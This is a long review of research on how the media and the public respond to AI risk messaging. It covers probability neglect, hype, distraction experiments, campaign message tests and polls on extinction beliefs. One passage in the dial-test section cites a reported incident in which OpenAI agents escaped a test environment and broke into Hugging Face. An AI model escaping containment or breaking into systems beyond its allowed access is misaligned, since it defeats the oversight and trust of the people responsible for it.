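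The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related problem in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome provokes strong emotion, he argued, people focus on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. One of the clearest demonstrations comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock:

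| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the bad outcome became 99 times as likely, participants would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock.

If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, a 10% probability will alarm them hardly more than a 1% probability, and leaving the probability out will make little difference. That would help explain why the one-sentence statement worked so well in the press. However, people can pay attention to an unlikely catastrophe without neglecting its probability. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an average loss of 80 million, which would justify a great deal of attention. To show neglect, a researcher would have to give different groups different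 probabilities of an AI catastrophe and find that their concern barely differed.

### Newsworthiness and the issue-attention cycle

Editors have far more stories than they can publish and tend to prefer those that are new, negative, dramatic or about famous people. A warning of extinction from the head of an AI company meets all these criteria. Online publishing has strengthened the preference, because a headline now competes for clicks with every other headline on the screen. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analyzed thousands of headline tests by the website Upworthy and found that each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. Roe and Perkins suggest that competition for clicks has encouraged sensational headlines about AI. This competition would also explain how alarm could be common in headlines while existential threats were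 rare in the articles, although the two counts come from different samples.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem tends to rise and fall. For some time, only specialists care about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people demand a quick solution. They gradually realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. They become bored or discouraged, another issue takes over, and attention settles at a low level, though new institutions created to deal with the problem often remain. Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly. That condition fits the risk of extinction from AI well, but it would fit widespread job losses poorly.

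Coverage of AI has risen and fallen more than once. Vicsek and colleagues found that the three American newspapers paid little attention to AI until about 2016, reached a peak in 2019, then lost interest until ChatGPT led to a much larger surge in 2023. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites research showing similar spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Downs's cycle explains the falls better than the repeated rises. AI companies release more powerful systems every few months, which gives journalists new reasons to return to the subject, and the environmental problems of 1972 had no equivalent.

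Roger Kasperson and colleagues offered a broader account in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through stations, such as scientists, campaign groups, journalists and government agencies, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The public's response then has further effects, such as new laws or falling share prices. The route from the extinction statement to the British summit looks like a case of amplification, because researchers made a claim, company heads endorsed it, newspapers put it in headlines, and politicians repeated it.

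Kasperson's framework helps trace how this happened, but it predicts little. In it, any station can weaken or strengthen a signal, so the framework fits both a warning that dominates the news and one that nobody notices. To test it on AI, a researcher would need to specify beforehand which stations would amplify which messages.

### How promises and warnings attract money and allies

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future affect what people do in the present. Their main idea, as Vicsek and colleagues summarize it, is that promises attract investors, give researchers a shared agenda and make policy decisions look legitimate. If enough people act on a promise, they can help make it come true. Suppose a company claims that AI will soon do most office work. Investors fund larger systems, students choose to study machine learning, and governments approve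 new power stations. The company is then closer to fulfilling its promise than if nobody had believed it.

Warnings can work the same way. A researcher who says that AI may escape human control gives donors a reason to fund safety research and governments a reason to create new agencies. The warning also implies that AI could become very powerful, since it would have to be to threaten humanity. The same sentence about superintelligence can therefore lead an investor to spend more on building AI and a safety campaigner to spend more on controlling it.

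The historian of technology Lee Vinsel argued in 2021 that critics often reinforce exaggerated claims about technology. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. For instance, if a company announces that its software can replace every lawyer, a critic who responds with an essay about the coming collapse of the legal profession is advertising the software. A more useful critic would first check whether the software can do the work.

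Vinsel's advice is sound, but it doesn't show that every alarming claim about AI is hype. Some of the companies' predictions have come true. METR's measurements show that a critic who dismissed every such forecast in 2023 would have been badly wrong about programming. Whether a warning repeats hype depends on the evidence for the capability it assumes.

### Who gains, and who means it

AI companies have the most obvious interest in extreme framings, because a technology that could transform or destroy the world sounds very valuable. O'Shaughnessy argued that discussing future systems also helps a company avoid questions about its current ones. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for future AI systems but said they were not meant for what existing models could do. According to O'Shaughnessy, Altman brushed off questions about privacy and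 copyright. The voluntary commitments that companies then negotiated with the White House applied only to models more powerful than any that had been released.

This is good evidence that the framing was useful to OpenAI, but it doesn't show why Altman chose it. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity takes a considerable risk, since legislators might believe it and impose rules that slow the company down. Stricter licensing might still benefit a large company if smaller competitors could not afford to comply, a danger O'Shaughnessy also raised.

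Safety advocates gain donations, recruits and access to politicians when people take extinction seriously. Critics of the companies can also gain in ways other than the criti-hype that Vinsel described. For example, a researcher who studies discrimination by algorithms can get more attention by attacking a famous warning about extinction than by publishing another study of hiring software. Journalists get readers from both sides. Stories about AI may reflect commercial, political, social and normative interests, according to the Hertie School's description of a 2024 article by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues. These stories include one about existential risk, one that favours rapid development and one about immediate harms, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024).

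People's interests alone cannot explain what they say about AI, because those who sincerely believe it could kill everyone would also talk about it a great deal. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argues that the main disagreement is over whether superintelligence is coming at all. People who expect it see AI as unlike any earlier technology, while those who don't argue about AI as they did about social media and cryptocurrency. He adds that few of the people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. Most of them think disaster is possible if companies proceed carelessly, just as someone can want power stations regulated without believing that electricity will kill us all.

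One way to tell belief from self-interest is to look for people whose warnings went against their own interests. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he had no product to sell. Bengio began to describe the dangers of a field he had spent decades building. These cases make it hard to dismiss the extinction statement as marketing, but they are little evidence of what motivated the company heads who also signed it. Even a sincere person may choose the version of a belief that attracts the most funding or attention, so belief and self-interest can both motivate the same signatory.

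### Why people turn away from extreme messages

Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of organizations that campaign on AI, argue that warnings of extinction face three psychological barriers.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. The evidence for the theory is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments in many laboratories and failed to reproduce the result. People do avoid some conversations about death, such as those about a relative's cancer, but it doesn't follow that they avoid news about AI for the same reason.

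The second barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After four months they can do two-hour tasks, an increase of one hour. Someone who expects another hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks after two years, but six doublings give 64 hours. A scenario like *AI 2027*, which depends on this kind of acceleration, will then seem unrealistic to them. This barrier affects beliefs about how fast AI will progress more than beliefs about how severe the consequences would be. A person may readily imagine that superintelligence would be dangerous but not expect to see it.

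The third is that people find it hard to engage with things unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, and an accountant can imagine losing a job to one. Almost nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover, and the closest comparison is usually a film, which can make the danger seem like fiction.

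Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had a large effect on public opinion even though it was about mass death. Their explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, the main obstacle for AI warnings is that people can't relate them to anything they have seen or lived through, and the tendency to avoid thinking about death matters less, since the film also reminded its viewers of death.

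A simpler explanation, which requires no psychological bias, is that many people may ignore warnings of extinction because they think extinction is very unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks improbable. Advocates who believe the risk is high and sceptics who doubt it both have a reason to look for biases that would explain why others disagree with them.

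### Winning the headline and losing the reader

Extreme messages can both attract attention and drive people away, because these effects occur at different stages. Novelty and dread matter most when an editor decides whether to run a story and when a reader decides whether to open it. Plausibility and personal relevance then have more influence on whether the reader believes the story, remembers it or acts on it.

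A news story can attract more readers than another but prompt fewer letters to elected representatives. Suppose 100,000 people see a headline about extinction and another 100,000 see one about AI replacing local office workers. The extinction story attracts 4,000 readers, and 1% of them write to their representative, which makes 40 letters. The jobs story attracts 2,000 readers, and 5% of them write, which makes 100 letters. The newspaper's editor sees that the extinction story attracted twice as many readers and commissions more stories about extinction, while the representative hears mostly about jobs.

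A message's content also affects what readers can do in response. Readers of a story about job losses can take obvious steps, such as learning a new skill, joining a union or asking an employer about its plans. The extinction statement was addressed to people who set global priorities and included nothing for anyone else to do, so even a reader who agreed with it might have no reason to keep thinking about it.

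Someone who finds a warning about extinction far-fetched may dismiss the whole subject of AI, or may turn to harms that seem more real. In an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, people who read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present-day harms. This suggests that an extreme message can fail to persuade readers without making them care less about those harms.

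## Experiments and message tests with the public

The Zurich experiment is the most direct test so far of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from the harms AI already causes. It is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign different texts to respondents and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups should come from the texts. Campaign groups and pollsters have also tested messages about AI, usually with weaker methods and in the hope of promoting a policy. When researchers ask people what would move them to act, messages about jobs and children do better than warnings of extinction.

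### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

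Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. They came to think that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

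The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no result.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
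| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 were false, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives by chance.

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only number in the table that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed the corrected threshold and did not reappear in June with a larger sample. The June margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as large as May's but not one of 0.1 or 0.2. A plain average of the two rounds gives a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which few people would call distraction even if it were real.

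In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate harms. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects that the ratings show only that people find existential harms less likely, not that they care less about them. The objection is fair, since none of the three questions measured how worried participants were.

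The impact ratings are also odd because participants gave existential and immediate harms about the same score, although a catastrophe for humanity would presumably be far worse than biased software. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves too little room for someone who gives job losses an eight to rate a catastrophe much higher. Or people may not have pictured the catastrophe in any detail.

The larger weakness of this evidence against the distraction hypothesis is that participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee has a limited number of hearing days. Participants also answered immediately after seeing the headlines once, so the results are little evidence about people who have read such headlines every week for three years. The article tests only whether headlines about extinction reduce concern about immediate harms. As a commenter under the LessWrong post noted, attention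 to immediate harms could still reduce concern about extinction.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The data don't support a much stronger claim.

### Distraction beyond individual opinion

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, used to make the distraction argument. When the Zurich article came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he doubts two versions of the argument, one about what individuals think and one about the coalitions that lobby governments. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order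 on AI, people who worry about safety and people who worry about ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even while refusing to work together.

The post itself claims the reverse, that hostility to "AI ethics" in Washington has made the word "safety" a liability, and that people who want to discuss extinction now struggle to be heard. Neither claim comes with data, and both are the impressions of people close to the dispute.

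A philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), breaks the distraction argument into steps that a critic would have to prove. One version holds that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the investment, in which case the talk would not have caused the distraction. Even if the talk did bring in money, the critic would need to show that the money reduced efforts to address present harms. The paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current problems. This is close to O'Shaughnessy's complaint about Altman's testimony, and a public survey could not confirm or refute it.

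*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the Zurich result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

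A few headlines about extinction do not seem to make ordinary readers care noticeably less about bias or job losses, and critics should stop saying that they do. An experiment on individual readers cannot show whether years of such talk have changed what governments fund or regulate, because that is a question about institutions.

### Good news against bad news

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) compared favourable and unfavourable descriptions of AI in a March 2020 experiment with 1,936 American adults. All participants read a definition of AI, and most also read one or both of two further sentences. The "social progress" sentence reported the view that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence reported the view that AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity".

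On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Neither sentence clearly changed support compared with no sentence.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of household gadgets or of killer robots from films. The pictures had no clear effect alone, but they seemed to reinforce a sentence that matched them. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who read the hopeful sentence beside images of Alexa and Siri to 2.22 among those who read the frightening one beside Skynet and Ultron. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because each of the sixteen combinations of text and picture had only about 120 people.

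Researchers at Georgia State University tested much longer messages in May 2024. About 1,700 Americans read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and a control group of 1,330 read only a definition. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and daily life by 0.80 points, while the benefit article raised them by 0.40. Support for further AI development fell by 0.67 points with the risk article and rose by 0.24 with the benefit article. The published text gives the same two figures for whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which may be a copying error. As a share of the scale, the gap in support between the two articles was more than three times the gap that Bingaman and colleagues found using single sentences.

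The bad news also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, made people more inclined to want every problem understood before a release, and lowered their trust in science in general. The good news changed none of these attitudes.

The comparison with the control group is flawed, however, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up more than 50% larger than either article group. If the rule removed impatient people only from the article groups, that may explain some of the difference in results. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups.

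*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The Georgia State article on benefits, which covered medicine, work, policing and education, did not lower support for regulation. Readers may find it easier to drop a demand for rules when a message reassures them about the specific problem those rules would solve.

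These experiments show that tone matters and that a full article has a larger effect than a single sentence. They provide much less evidence about extreme scenarios. The Pandora's box sentence mentioned both disrupted lives and the end of humanity, so we can't tell which one readers reacted to. The Georgia State article on risks covered surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write, which could all occur in a moderate-progress scenario.

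### A politician's story about jobs

The largest experiment concerns economic disruption. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most of them read a statement by an invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised some support for AI and some protection for workers. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they read it more carefully than most voters listen to a speech.

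They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. In the control group 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The statements changed those shares as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
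| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The balanced statement made people more likely to want government action but less likely to sign a request for it. In their summary, Battiston and colleagues say that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but this holds for two of their three statements and not for the pessimistic one. A simpler reading is that the pessimistic statement about jobs matched what people already believed. About two thirds of the control group expected AI to reduce employment before reading anything. The statements also had the strongest effects on people who started out with the opposite view, so they brought opinions closer together.

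Another possible explanation is that each politician ended by promising to act. People who have just heard that a politician will deal with a problem may see less need for a petition. A version without the promises would show whether they matter.

Wanting intervention did not always mean wanting particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, regulation and education. Two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. An American election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between, but effects normally fade this quickly when people read something only once.

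Saying they would sign a petition was also a poor predictor of whether participants did. Nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign, and about 3% did. The link to the petition came only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to statements, so nobody knows whether any of the three statements increased actual signatures.

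### The same danger in a different tone

Two smaller studies covered only the dangers of AI and varied how the text presented them. A master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, tested fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk on 1,200 Americans. The fearful version raised people's estimates of the danger most, while the hopeful version increased support for regulation most, apparently because it also persuaded readers that regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and strong emotion of either kind made people more willing to read up on the subject or talk about it.

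So messages about "extinction" can differ, and so can their effects. Campaigners who want people to believe in the danger should probably write different leaflets from those who want people to back a licensing law, even if they agree on every fact.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories about statistics. Participants also rated the stories about a victim as more vivid, and the researchers attribute the difference in concern to vividness. That explanation is less certain than the other findings, because people may call a story vivid because it worried them. If it is right, though, extinction is harder to raise concern about, because it would kill eight billion people but has no identifiable victim so far.

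### What campaign groups have tested

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran the best-known test by campaigners for the campaign agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They say openly that they want to mobilize people to demand rules that reduce AI risks, including extinction. They hope worry about jobs and children will make AI a higher political priority and so make those rules possible.

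Researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of "most compelling" picks minus the number of "least compelling" picks, divided by the number of times the message appeared. A message that appeared 300 times, with 120 picks for most compelling and 30 for least, would score 0.3.

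Forced choice prevents people from calling everything very important, which was a problem with the Zurich ratings. Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored well, and more evenly across the three messages. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were voted worst more often than best, with existential risk last overall.

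Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that existential risk did worst across all demographic groups, but their results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist, without which the theme would have averaged zero. Since one message can change a theme's average this much, three messages are too few to judge existential risk by, and another writer's message might have scored better.

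The method also ranks the 18 messages only against each other, so a message's rank doesn't show how persuasive it was. There was no comparison group that read no message, so the test can't show whether the message about extinction persuaded anyone. Comments from the accompanying focus groups are also in tension with the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

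Other groups define success differently. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. The institute, an American non-profit that advises advocates on communication, drew on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Its researchers began by listing what a good frame had to accomplish. A frame that frightened people into demanding a halt to AI could fail to meet such criteria but still suit a campaign with different goals.

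### Tests without a control group

A control group shows what people would have answered without the message. If a test has no control group, any change in answers could have causes other than the message.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would do so within a century. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and it rose more after videos than after articles. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or ranked it higher the second time, and 64% did so after the most effective article or video.

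Part of the rise in the average is probably real, because the Zurich headlines had a similar effect compared with a proper control group. The size of the rise is doubtful, because people who answer a question, watch a video about AI killing everyone, and then get the same question ten minutes later can easily guess which answer the researchers are hoping for.

The 40% figure is weaker still, because the scoring counted any move upwards as a success and any move downwards as no effect. Suppose a video has no effect, but people reconsider their lists anyway, and out of 50 participants 15 move AI up, 15 move it down and 20 leave it where it was. The researchers would report that the video had raised awareness in 30% of viewers. They could easily have revealed the problem by showing another group a video about volcanoes.

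In a dial group, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences win people over or lose them, and then ask why. This is a good way to find a confusing phrase or an argument that sounds phoney. It can't show how many voters a script would persuade, because the groups are small and the participants hear one another talk.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The research firm names no client, but it sorted its scripts into "pro-safety" and "opposition", and the document reads as advice to the pro-safety side. It recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to emerging problems, future catastrophes and,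 finally, specific regulations.

The two rounds support one part of that sequence, the use of a real incident, better than they support the sequence itself. The July script already moved from present worries to catastrophe, and it quoted warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real to them.

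Engagious credits the new story. That explanation is plausible and fits the finding about vividness, but the firm had also replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanizing, and added an admission to the script that all this sounded like science fiction. It also never tested the parts in a different order. Someone who heard about Hugging Face first and jobs afterwards might have reacted just as strongly.

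Participants in the July round supported all six proposed regulations, including compulsory incident reports and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds in a larger sample, campaigners for those rules may not need to convince people of the risk of extinction first.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank, used a simpler test. It has campaigned against preemption, the proposal to stop individual states from regulating AI. For Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, it asked voters whether they agreed with five quotations, without saying whose they were:

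| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves an elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a duty | 32% |

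Hiding the speakers' names was sensible, because many people would otherwise have judged the speaker instead of the statement. But the quotations still differ in almost every respect. The Pope asked engineers to be thoughtful, which hardly anyone opposes, while Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, made several bold claims, and a reader who rejected one might have rejected them all. The figures show which statements voters already liked, but not whether reading them changed anyone's mind. Toscano and Stone offer respondents' complaints of a pro-AI slant as evidence that their questions were fair, but the complaints mainly show how strongly some respondents felt.

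None of the five quotations mentions extinction, but they do cover the opposite extreme, the promise of abundance. The most sweeping praise of AI won the least agreement and divided voters almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing. Fewer voters (18%) disagreed with Altman's narrower claim about science. Participants in the dial groups also did not believe claims of miraculous gains in health, food and prosperity. Neither test had a control group, but the two used different methods and produced the same pattern. The public seems to discount promises of a transformed world at least as heavily as warnings of extinction.

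### Concern, persuasion and action

Headlines about extinction raise people's sense of the danger in Zurich's experiments, yet extinction comes last in Seismic's ranking. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the tests made different comparisons and measured different things.

The result of a message test depends on what the message is compared with. Suppose that 10% of people would contact their representative about AI without any prompting, 12% would after a message about extinction, and 16% would after a message about jobs. An experimenter who compared the extinction message with no message would report that it works, while a pollster who asked people to choose between the two messages would report that it loses to the jobs message. Both would be right, but a campaign that could afford only one advertisement should rely on the pollster's result.

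Concern about a danger, persuasion (a change in what people believe or which policies they support) and willingness to act are also different outcomes, and each only weakly predicts the next. The Georgia State article on risks shifted people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points but their support for regulation by only 0.21. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the balanced statement raised demand for intervention but lowered willingness to sign, and about fourteen people promised to sign for every one who did. In the dial groups, people who felt little concern about catastrophe still supported the rules.

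The same caution applies to the advice to talk about jobs instead of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people thought would make them act, and people are poor judges of that. The closest thing to a trial of the advice is the three-country experiment, in which the pessimistic statement about jobs did not increase willingness to sign a petition. That statement came from an imaginary politician, not a campaign advertisement, so the result doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking. But nobody has yet shown that a message about jobs gets more people to act than a message about extinction does. Showing that would take random assignment, a control group and a real action that researchers can trace to each message, such as a call to a representative's office.

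### Fast and slow progress

None of these tests varied the speed of AI progress while keeping the harm the same. They compared good outcomes with bad ones, or bad outcomes with terrible ones, so nearly all of this evidence concerns severity. It does not directly support the claim that rapid-progress scenarios attract more attention than moderate ones.

The closest test of how the pace of AI progress affects public attitudes is a 2023 experiment by Choi, which described the effects of AI as arriving in either the near or the distant future. People who read that the effects were near saw greater risks but no greater benefits. If that result is general, a rapid-progress scenario will alarm the public more than a slow one with the same ending, and the promise of an early cure for cancer will do little to offset that alarm. However, when effects arrive is not quite the same as how fast AI progresses,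 since a harm can be close either because AI is improving quickly or because slow progress has nearly reached it.

A better test would tell one group that AI will eliminate five million jobs in three years and another that it will do so in fifteen, and would tell two more groups about a medical advance on the same two timetables. Even this test would not hold the harm fully constant, because losing the jobs faster gives workers less time to retrain and governments less time to help them. A respondent who reacted more strongly to the faster version might be reacting to that greater harm.

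## What polls show about belief in extreme outcomes and the priority given to AI

Opinion polls record what people think without first showing them a message, whereas people in message tests answer minutes after reading one chosen for them. Some polls also measure how AI ranks against other issues voters care about. Many people tell pollsters they expect AI to end in disaster, but few of them treat it as a leading political issue.

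### Voters who expect extinction

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly 25% thought extinction from AI was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

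Only about 2% of voters (27 minus 25) both thought extinction likely and listed AI as a top issue, while another 4% listed AI but did not think extinction likely. AI was therefore a top issue for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both shares rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to the priority people gave AI.

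The "don't care" in the headline is inaccurate, because people can be concerned about an issue without making it a priority. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Many of the 27% may also not hold the belief firmly, since people can tell a pollster that something is likely without consequence.

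A Swedish survey suggests that timing is another reason. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024 about whether and when AI would bring about six developments. The respondents were about a quarter of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults who were invited.

| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
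|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Much better living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
| Machines that do every type of job as well as people | 28% | 13% |

About two thirds of the Swedes who expected mass unemployment thought it would come within ten years. Fewer than three in ten of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought it would arrive that soon. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI in the 2040s can reasonably give more weight to this year's electricity bill when voting, but this is only an inference because the survey did not ask about priorities.

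More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. This order is odd for people with a clear picture of the future, although the answers don't contradict each other, since a machine might escape control without being able to do every job. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about all types of jobs made people more sceptical.

The fears also tended to occur together. A statistical analysis divided respondents into three groups. In the second largest, which made up 42% of respondents, about two thirds expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 70% expected mass unemployment. Four fifths of this group also expected medical breakthroughs, so its members were not pessimistic about technology in general.

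Some voters may also think their vote can't change what happens with AI. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an autumn 2026 poll by AP and the research centre NORC, quotes a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Few respondents thought either party would handle AI better than the other, which makes AI a poor basis for choosing between candidates.

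### What AI's rank depends on

The same gap appears outside the United States. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the problems people considered important. Yet around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and 57% about its effect on jobs. The share concerned about losing control had barely changed since 2023 in various polls.

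A low rank for "AI" can understate how much people worry about it, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may choose "unemployment" from the list. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. Similarly, the polling firm Blue Rose Research argues in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* that American voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat.

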